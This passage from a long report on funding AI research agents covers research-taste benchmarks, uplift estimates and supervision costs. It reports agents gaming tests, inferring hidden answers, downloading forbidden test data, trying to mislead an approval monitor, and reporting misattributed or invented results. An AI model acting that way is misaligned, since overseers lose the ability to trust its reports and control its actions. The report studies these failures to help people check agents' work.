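which gives m ≈ 0.64. On these assumptions, the real gap between people and Fable 5 is about 23 points, compared with 17 in the published figures. But researchers who trained in the same few places may share mistakes, and then their agreement would overstate how often they are right.

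With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect on scores. A model that guesses has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 points, so it would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. Fable 5's 60 percent is about 55 correct pairs, nine more than expected from guessing. But it was the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best score would typically have been about 60 percent too. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same proposals appear in several pairs. The differences between most of the models therefore mean very little. People are probably better than Fable 5 on this test, but the human figure is also uncertain by about 9 points, so the size of the gap is unclear.

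Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing, however. It scored 48 percent with little reasoning and 60 percent with the most. When it had to mark one proposal at a time, its accuracy also rose, from 46 to 58 percent. No other model improved in both formats with more reasoning. Using more tokens on each decision may help a little, but only with some models.

Baig and colleagues also reported in their summary that Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 percent come from the same setup, it got only about four of the other 18 right, much worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions had told both the models and the human researchers not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed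 the question, the models improved by 17 points on these pairs, so some of the gap might close without any deep improvement in judgement.

Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences was less useful, helping some models but not others. The models' written justifications suggest that they often relied on crude rules, such as judging by which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

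### How good is human taste?

The human figure of 77 percent comes from clear cases left after heavy filtering. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. The researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, while the models had no discussion. The 77 percent figure therefore doesn't show that any experienced researcher can pick the better proposal three times out of four.

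Baig and colleagues studied the recorded discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 23 percent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In another 21 percent, they put different weights on importance, novelty and the chance of success. More careful reading wouldn't fix these two causes, which were the largest, but it would fix the 17 percent of cases in which one researcher had misread the proposal.

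This weakens the case for paying a researcher to rank hundreds of agent-written proposals, since a second researcher might rank them very differently. Human taste may still be useful, though. One model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been about equally good, and researchers usually spend more than ten minutes choosing a project they will work on for a year.

Outside safety, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the work of research communities in four areas, including code generation, and found the proposals much weaker. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the agents' proposals closest to human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success.

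*IdeaTaste* found that agents were better at finding a community's general directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. If safety research is similar, a funder who has a person pick the topics would also need somebody with good judgement to review how each agent plans to tackle its topic.

Research jobs in general still need people, even with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

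### Using experiments to judge arguments

To work around weak human judgement, Carlsmith suggests automating empirical safety research first, then using it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work.

Some of these ways help people examine the work itself. An AI system could break a long argument into smaller claims for people to check, or two systems could debate it in front of a human judge. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight. Other ways help people decide whether to trust the system that produced the work. Researchers can study how a model behaves on tasks they can check, then try to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception.

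Agents can run experiments on all of these methods. For example, they could give judges questions with known answers, try 50 forms of debate, and measure which form most often leads the judges to the correct answer. Researchers would then use the best form on conceptual questions. If it worked there too, people could accept more conceptual research from AI systems without relying entirely on their own judgement.

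The weak point is that a method tested on questions with known answers may not work on questions without them. A debate format that helps people judge a physics problem may not help them judge a theory about systems that don't exist yet. Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments are harder to run in such areas, and he leaves open how far scalable oversight can go. He notes that a huge team of untrained people would probably do badly at judging new work in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces. A scheming model (one that pursues power while hiding its aims) could also behave well in the experiments and then sabotage the later work.

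Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic partly because he doubts that the first stage, building AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, needs major conceptual breakthroughs. He thinks it mainly needs much more of the kind of empirical work people already do. If he is right, funders can buy useful work for some time before the lack of good judges for conceptual research becomes the main obstacle. But he thinks conceptual work helps people decide which experiments matter, so funders need someone with good judgement even for that early spending.

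### Trying everything instead of choosing well

Perhaps agents don't need taste if attempts are cheap enough. If 2 percent of ideas work and each test costs $500, a success costs $25,000 on average. A researcher whose taste doubles the success rate would cut that to $12,500, but so would halving the price of a test. As computing gets cheaper, funders might care less about choosing ideas well and more about trying a wide range of them.

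This works only if the ideas differ and the test can detect a success. Copies of one model may produce similar ideas, and their unusual ideas may not be good. In *IdeaTaste*, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the agents had mostly found weak directions rather than neglected opportunities. Experts can undervalue strange ideas, and a few proposals may be excellent even if the average is poor, but a funder still needs a way to identify them.

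A better argument against relying on taste is that people can invent new measurements. Carlsmith notes that questions about deceptive models were once almost entirely theoretical, and that researchers can now test some of them because models have become more capable. frmsaul wants the field to build many more safety benchmarks, so that agents can work on the scored problems while people develop theories of what might go wrong and design the next measurements.

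*TastyBench* tries to measure research taste without asking experts, by comparing models' rankings of papers with how quickly each paper gathers citations. This is far cheaper than asking ten researchers to mark proposals, and it records what happened after publication. But papers also gather citations because they are fashionable or introduce a popular tool. An agent that learned to predict citations might become good at choosing popular topics and still miss an important problem that few people work on.

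### Turning a vague question into a score

A funder might want to know whether people can trust a model's explanations of its own answers. No program can score answers to that question, so a researcher narrows it.

The researcher collects 1,000 multiple-choice questions and gives each one to the model twice, the second time with a hint that a professor favours a particular wrong answer. In 200 cases, the model switches to the professor's answer. Another model reads the explanations for those 200 answers and finds 50 in which the model credits the hint. The score is therefore 25 percent, and agents can now try to raise it.

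By Monday, an agent has retrained the model, which still switches its answer in 200 cases but now credits the hint in 180 of them, for a score of 90 percent. Then the researcher reads some of the other explanations and finds that the model has learned to mention professors whether or not they affected its answer. It now credits the hint in 700 of the 800 cases where its answer stayed the same, up from 40 before the retraining.

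The researcher changes the score to the share of correct credits minus the share of false ones:

Before: 50/200 − 40/800 = 20 points

After: 180/200 − 700/800 = 2.5 points

The agent's best method made the explanations less informative, as measured by the new score. The researcher can now let the agents try again and hold out a test with a different kind of hint, such as a note saying that most people chose a certain answer.

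Even this improved score covers only a small part of the funder's question. It measures whether the model's explanation mentions a planted hint that the model used. The model's answers may also depend on habits from training that nobody knows about, or on a mixture of causes too complicated for any short explanation. The model also has no incentive to hide the professor's influence, but a model that had sabotaged a program might have a strong incentive to hide it. If the agents raise the score from 20 points to 80, the researcher investigating a suspected case of sabotage still has to decide whether to believe the model's explanation.

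## Estimating how much agents add to an existing team

Most research agents work under a member of staff, who picks the task, corrects the agent along the way and decides what to do with the result. A funder who pays for this work needs to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply the output of a person or team. If 10 researchers with agents produce as much as 15 would without them, the uplift is 1.5, and the agents have added as much output as hiring five more researchers would.

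Estimates of the multiplier from adding agents range from about 0.8, which is a loss, to 13. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, got both figures from work done within a single year. The models improved in between, but much of the difference comes from differences in what METR measured.

### From faster coding to faster research

An agent that does one part of a project ten times faster doesn't finish the whole project ten times sooner. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and five of them go on coding and running experiments. If agents cut those five weeks to half a week, the project takes five and a half weeks, so the team works 1.8 times as fast. In general:

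speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the original work that agents accelerate, and k is the factor by which they accelerate it. With k = 10, the team works 1.8 times as fast if f = 0.5 and 3.6 times as fast if f = 0.8. Even if the coding took no time, the team in the example would be only twice as fast, because choosing the question, interpreting the results and writing up would still take five weeks. So the share of a team's work that agents can take on usually matters more than how fast they do it. The factor k must also include the time people spend instructing the agents and reviewing their output.

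It is easy to get f wrong because it describes how people worked before they had AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings. Putting f = 0.5 and k = 4 into the formula gives 1.6, but METR's answer is 2.5. Without the agent, the coding would have taken 16 hours, so the researcher now does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day. Coding makes up 16 of those 20 hours, so f is 0.8, and the formula then gives 2.5. But the researcher is 2.5 times as productive only if they have a use for that much code.

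### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

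The slowdown no longer applies, because agents have improved a lot since early 2025. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and their measured speed still matters, because many later estimates rely on people's impressions.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4 percent less for the new recruits. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR (2026) explained why it didn't trust these numbers. Many developers stayed out of the study because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.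 Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

METR's trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it harder to time their tasks. As agents get better, this kind of trial gets harder to run, because fewer people will join the control group for what a non-profit can afford to pay.

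METR avoided the problem in a pilot last month, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by letting everybody use AI. It randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This result helps a funder decide whether to pay for a newer model, but it doesn't show how much either model adds compared with no AI. The task also had an unusually clear score, the running time of the script.

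Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) comes closer than these trials to what a funder would do, which is to pay for access and see what people produce. In March 2026, Anthropic gave two free months of Claude Code, its coding agent, to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted such tools. After six months, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group, but they hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

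The control group could use AI too, and 35 percent of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42 percent of the researchers with free access. The 14 percent figure therefore probably understates how much agents helped the researchers who adopted them. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper. But the trial is a reason to be wary of grant reports that count projects started, because that number rose while the number of finished papers didn't.

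### Speed and value

A team can also estimate uplift from its own records. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. METR divided these estimates by the time the staff had spent, which it measured by counting ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

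METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on uplift, partly because the transcripts leave out everything people do without an agent. The language model also tended to overestimate, giving longer times than people did in most of the 34 cases METR used to test it. The person with the highest ratio kept more than two agents running on average, while most of the others rarely ran more than one. Running several at once may raise productivity, or some of the agents may have been doing work nobody much needed.

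People use agents for work they would never have done by hand. METR found that three and a half of one staff member's eight finished pieces of work were of this kind, and that they accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time that person's tasks would have taken without AI. If a researcher spends an hour getting an agent to build an interactive chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand, they are 20 times as fast on that task. But if the chart was worth only half an hour of their time, they would have done better to skip it.

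For this reason, METR distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. A funder is paying for that value, which is harder to measure than speed.

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. In one version, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. This is a good question for funders to use because the answer is a number of staff. The median respondent estimated that the value multiplier had been 1.3 a year earlier and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

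These figures are probably too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking this is because its staff know about the 2025 trial and have learned to distrust their impressions, although they may also do work that agents help with less.

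METR recommends using larger samples and surveying managers, who have to decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile, rather than the people using the tools. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of its models. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. A grantee's survey is likely to have the same faults, and the grantee also has a reason to report a large gain.

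### What researchers at OpenAI spend

Researchers at a company that makes agents don't have to ration them, so their usage gives some idea of how much inference a researcher can find a use for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was above $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used coding agents only modestly. These figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

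OpenAI's agents also ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The 3.1 figure doesn't mean that agents made the team four times as productive, because an agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as many hours to the total as one that finds something. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

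OpenAI names two bottlenecks. The first is the tasks that are hardest to automate. Researchers spend more of their time on these as agents take over other tasks, which is what the formula above predicts. The second is computing power for experiments. Each experimenter ran a record number of experiments in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

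Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A similar change could matter a great deal to a small non-profit, because the people who answer such questions tend to be the ones whose time is most valuable to the organisation. Counts of code or experiments would not include the time they save.

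OpenAI's figures don't show how much inference is worth buying, because a researcher whose employer sells inference has little reason to stop when the next dollar no longer pays for itself. Surveys don't help much either, because they compare today's work with work done without AI, and most teams applying for a grant already use agents. A grant that raises a researcher's inference spending from $100 a day to $600 pays only for the extra $500, and none of these studies measured what that adds. It probably adds less per dollar than the first $100, which presumably goes to the most useful tasks.

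### What Anthropic's code output implies

The formula for bottlenecks assumes that a team always needs the same mix of coding and other work. In practice, a team that can code cheaply will probably do more of it, perhaps by running five versions of an experiment where it used to run one. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If coding becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other work and σ is 2, the team does about 2 percent more coding relative to other work. If σ is 0, the mix never changes, because extra code without extra thinking is like a left shoe without a right one. Uplift is then:

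U = [f × k^(σ − 1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0, this becomes the earlier formula. As σ approaches 1, it becomes U = k^f. When agents make half the work ten times faster, the uplift is 1.8 if σ is 0, 3.2 if σ is 1, and 5.5 if σ is 2. An estimate of uplift could therefore be wrong by a factor of three because of σ alone, even if we know exactly how fast the agents are.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found a way to make the answer depend much less on σ. He started from how much code people produce, not how fast they produce it. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI gave them no help with the other half. With σ = 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Other values of σ give almost the same answer:

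| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is low, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times the code, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. If σ is high, they spend nearly all day coding, and a smaller gain in speed explains the extra code. The two effects almost cancel when output has risen about eightfold. Kwa also rules out σ = 0, because code output could then have at most doubled. He thinks σ is at least 0.5, since anything lower would require an implausible gain in coding speed.

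Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, which accounts for agents helping more with throwaway code than with important code. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth roughly the same as a line in 2023. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

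His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa relied too much on one measurement. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5 times. Taking the square root of that gives an uplift of about 1.6. A reader of Kwa's post described a similar experience in product development, where a team could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

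Research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of AI research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing to the power of 0.45. Without more computing, an uplift of 2.83 for researchers would make research as a whole only 1.77 times as fast. A safety organisation that pays for agents but not for extra experiments could also find that its research speeds up by less than the uplift, though the exponents would differ.

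### Progress at Anthropic

METR has since tried to measure the pace of research at Anthropic directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reading internal data and interviewing about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

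The figure of two comes largely from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

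If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it has made research about 1.8 times as fast. Working backwards through Greenblatt's formula gives an uplift of about 2.9 for Anthropic's researchers, close to Kwa's 2.83. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it depends on rough exponents and on METR's guess of 80 percent.

The size of these gains has surprised specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

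A safety non-profit should probably expect a smaller gain than Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can use its unreleased models, they have far more chips, and their work suits agents better. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how well METR's result applies to messier work.

### What uplift means for hiring

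The same mathematics applies to a funder choosing between agents and people, but σ now measures how easily agents can replace researchers. Suppose a team splits $1 million evenly between salaries and agents, and the price of agent work then falls by three-quarters. If σ is 0.5, the team gets the most research by raising its spending on salaries to about $667,000. If σ is 1, it should keep the even split. If σ is 2, it should cut salaries to $200,000 and spend the rest on agents. Cheaper agents are therefore a reason to hire more people when σ is below 1 and fewer when it is above 1.

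AI safety funders also can't easily find more researchers. Suppose the same team can't hire anyone, so a donor gives it ten times as much agent work instead. Its output rises to 1.8 times the original level if σ is 0.5, and to 4.3 times if σ is 2. With a hundred times as much agent work, output rises to 2 times and 30 times the original level. A donor with billions to spend on inference is in effect betting that σ is high.

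Kwa's lower limit of 0.5 describes how easily researchers can substitute between coding and their other work, but nobody seems to have measured σ between agents and safety researchers. That σ is presumably high for work with a reliable automatic score, where Anthropic's agents ran for days with little help, and low for work where somebody has to judge each result. It should also rise as agents learn to handle more stages of a project. A funder who stops training junior researchers because σ looks high in one kind of work may, in a few years, have nobody who can direct agents in other kinds.

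### Safety researchers in particular

There is very little data on how much AI tools help safety researchers in particular. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, found it unclear whether the tools help safety teams as much as other teams. They suggest that safety work may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if models try to hide their misbehaviour. They want AI companies to track the difference, and they consider staff surveys one of the easiest ways to start.

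METR's studies of its own staff may come closest to such data, since METR works on AI risk. The seven people in the transcript study were mostly writing software, and their ratios of 1.5 to 13 are upper bounds. In the survey, METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value. Neither result is strong evidence about people who work on alignment theory or train models.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes how quickly one interpretability researcher's estimate changed. The researcher expected better tools for agents to make the team's work three to five times as fast. The team was trying to break a model's parameters into simpler parts. It spent most of its time running many small experiments on toy models, studying the charts, changing some settings and running the experiments again, and agents could do most of this work.

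Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved on to real models, so experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to read. People had to think carefully about which version to try next. If agents do their part ten times as fast, the bottleneck formula implies that the share of work they could speed up had fallen from about 0.8 to about 0.5, even though the team and its research question were the same. Both estimates are forecasts by one person. Another researcher, who had already set up their own work to get results quickly, replied that the drudgery isn't very easy to automate. With more time, that researcher would rather build better infrastructure than hand work to agents.

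A funder can make a similar estimate for each applicant by asking how much time the team spent on each stage of its last project. Suppose a group that runs experiments on small models spent 70 percent of its time coding and running them. If agents make that part ten times as fast, the group works 2.7 times as fast overall. A theory group that spent a fifth of its time on code can't become more than 1.25 times as fast through faster coding, however much inference the funder buys. Its estimate depends almost entirely on whether agents can help with the thinking.

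## Checking what the agents produce

Supervision cost is the human time and money spent building the test, directing the agents, setting up automatic checks, reading some of the results and repeating the experiments that matter most. If a funder pays only for tokens, the grantee has to cover this supervision, which can cost more than the tokens.

### Building the test

Wen and colleagues worked hard to make the tests in their April study difficult to game. On programming problems, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so a model couldn't do well by assuming that solutions to hard problems were wrong. The agents still found four ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted.

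On mathematics and code, the agents found patterns in the data that revealed many of the right answers, so they could ignore the weak teacher's labels. They also tested the programs by running them. In other cases, they trained the same model many times from different random starting points, kept the version that happened to do best and used it to train the next one. They also worked out a few of the hidden answers from the scores the server sent back.

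Engineers normally run a program to see whether it works, and doing so counted as cheating here only because the study was about learning from an unreliable teacher. The score showed how many answers were right but not where they came from. Listing every forbidden method in advance is hard, and when Wen and colleagues patched the tests, the agents found new ways to cheat. Limiting score requests helped only when the limit was very strict, at around 10 requests over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their requests and cheated in the same ways.

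Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on harder questions of the same kind.

This work takes time, but a funder can budget for it. In the August study, Chen and colleagues read about 50 questions and answers by hand for each benchmark, and the ten faults needed roughly 40 benchmarks, including the held-out ones. If each item takes two minutes, the reading would take about 67 hours and cost about $10,000 at the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Rejected benchmarks would add to the cost, but later runs can reuse the tests.

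### Steering

Some of the best evidence on how many agents one person can direct comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first proof, from 1995, ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In September, Anthropic published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to its paper *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

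In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how one researcher directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 6 billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved to a platform that showed which statements still needed a proof, so agents could find their own next task.

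Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. One agent led the other 999, and the software sent it 19 reminders of how much time remained. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as before. But people had already done much of the planning. They gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof.

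One person could direct so many agents because Lean checked that the steps were valid, so nobody had to read the 13 million lines of code. Most safety research has no equivalent of Lean, and a researcher who directs dozens of agents on an open-ended question can easily lose track of whether the agents' results are true.

Steering is more useful on such questions. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that pauses between rounds of work so a scientist can choose or edit the next hypothesis. In a study of home insurance, an economist had to keep correcting the agent because it tended to make causal claims when the task was to describe the data. Automatic scoring would probably have missed this.

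A scientist's steering added less when the task had a clear score, which was predicting how mutations affect proteins. With a scientist choosing directions over ten rounds, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.531 without one. The scientist may not account for all of this small gain, because the steered run used a stronger model for most of its rounds.

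### Automatic checks

Chen and colleagues built several safeguards into the August study. The system froze each agent's short paper before training began, so that the agent couldn't revise it after seeing the result. In addition to the monitor that looked for forbidden shortcuts, a second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. An agent that edited its code after approval had to submit it for approval again.

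File permissions kept the agents away from the held-out data, which is much stronger protection than telling them not to look. In the protein study, the unsteered agent downloaded the test data even though its instructions forbade it. The researchers identified the round in which this happened, restarted from the end of the previous round and blocked the relevant websites.

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' complete records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent had made training data that copied a benchmark's format. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fall into more than one group.

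None of the flagged methods was among the study's reported results. Only one reached the top three in its run, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. This is reassuring, but the 2.4 percent figure counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents made little effort to avoid detection. An agent that optimised harder for its score might hide its reasoning better.

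### How a real loss can pass a check

A method that makes a model safer may also make it less useful. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every retrained model on general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the retrained model's score was entirely below the interval for the original model's score.

Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten still passed.

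The test had 200 instruction prompts. Suppose a model succeeds on 70 percent of them. The margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 6.4 points

The original score and the new score each have a margin of about this size, so the two intervals stop overlapping only if the score falls by about 12.7 points or more. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, and say the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show they are unchanged.

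Requiring the two intervals not to overlap is also stricter than the usual test of whether two scores differ. The usual test allows for the errors partly cancelling, so its threshold is smaller by a factor of √2. That threshold would have been about 8 to 9 points here, so the five largest falls would probably have failed.

Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the fall in all ten methods' scores. If none of the methods did any harm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. The true chance is higher because the ten runs used only five different models, so a lucky original score could affect more than one comparison. Still, a funder who saw only that each method passed would miss a loss that is fairly obvious when the results are side by side.

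The lenient rule makes some sense during the search, because with about 150 methods and three tests each, a strict rule would throw out many harmless methods by chance. A team could use the lenient rule for the search, then give the few winners a longer test. Four times as many questions would halve the threshold. The longer test matters most for prompt injection, because a model that has become worse at following instructions in general will also follow fewer hidden ones, and so look safer.

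### Errors in papers written by agents

In the August study, a separate program posted the scores, so agents couldn't misreport them. Agents that write up their own results make many mistakes. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. An AI judge checked whether each paper the agents wrote matched the work behind it, and only 21 of 135 passed. Six of the agents failed on all 15 problems, while the best failed on four.

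Most of the unsupported numbers weren't invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report one model's accuracy as another's.

This makes the obvious automatic check, searching for a reported number anywhere in the files, nearly useless. It accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a better program that also uses the surrounding text to find the right source. People agreed with 92 percent of its certifications. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were also correct, so somebody still has to check them.

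The failure rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a different AI judge, twice as many passed. The figure of 21 out of 135 therefore suggests that these errors are common, but it is less reliable as an estimate of how common.

Other studies also found high error rates, mostly with older models. Beel and colleagues (2025) tested the AI Scientist, an early system that writes whole papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that five of the 12 experiments in that test failed to run properly and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), agents described side experiments they had never run, though their instructions forbade it. These descriptions appeared in the supporting analysis, which readers are less likely to check closely than the main results.

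### Reading a selection

Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 write-ups in the August study would take a researcher about 40 full-time weeks and cost about $240,000 at $150 an hour. In practice, people have to choose which ones to read.

| What people read | Write-ups | Cost at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,601 | $240,150 |
| The top three methods for each fault | 30 | $4,500 |
| Everything the monitor flagged | 39 | $5,850 |
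| A random sample of the rest | 100 | $15,000 |

The three smaller rows together cost about $25,000. The random sample is the most expensive of them, but the only one that can show how much cheating the monitor misses. If people find no cheating in 100 random write-ups, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 percent. That could still mean more than 40 undetected cases. They would need to read about 300 write-ups and find no cheating to bring the limit down to 1 percent.

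Checks of agents' work often use small samples. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that collect and combine the results of published studies. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step of the finished process, and an audit agent checked another 30. The audit agent found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with a sample of 30, as many as one paper in ten could still contain such an error.

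Wen and colleagues were more optimistic about this work, saying they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. But even if each method takes less time to check than to propose, people can end up with more work in total when agents produce many methods. The human researchers in the August study had up to eight hours for each of their 30 ideas, or at most 240 hours in total. If checking each of the agents' 1,601 methods took one hour, an eighth of the time allowed for a human idea, checking them all would take 1,601 hours.

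Wen and colleagues could also use a score to decide which solutions deserved attention, and they knew the problem well. They expect agents' ideas to become harder to verify if agents are rewarded only for results.

The number of agents a person can supervise also depends on how much of the agents' output they read. Each agent in the August study produced roughly 15 methods a day. A person who spent an hour on each write-up could read eight in an eight-hour day, so they couldn't keep up with even one agent. If they read only the best three of every 150, they could keep up with about 27 agents.

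This selection is much harder when the research has no score. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) asked groups of agents to make progress in six areas of science and engineering, without giving them any ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced enough material for 45 papers and eight experimental programmes. The two researchers estimated that reviewing all 53 would take one person about 160 working days, at three days each. At $150 an hour, the review would cost about $190,000, while the subscriptions used to do the work cost $800 a month.

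Their figure of three days is an assumption, and they think it is more likely to be too low than too high. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

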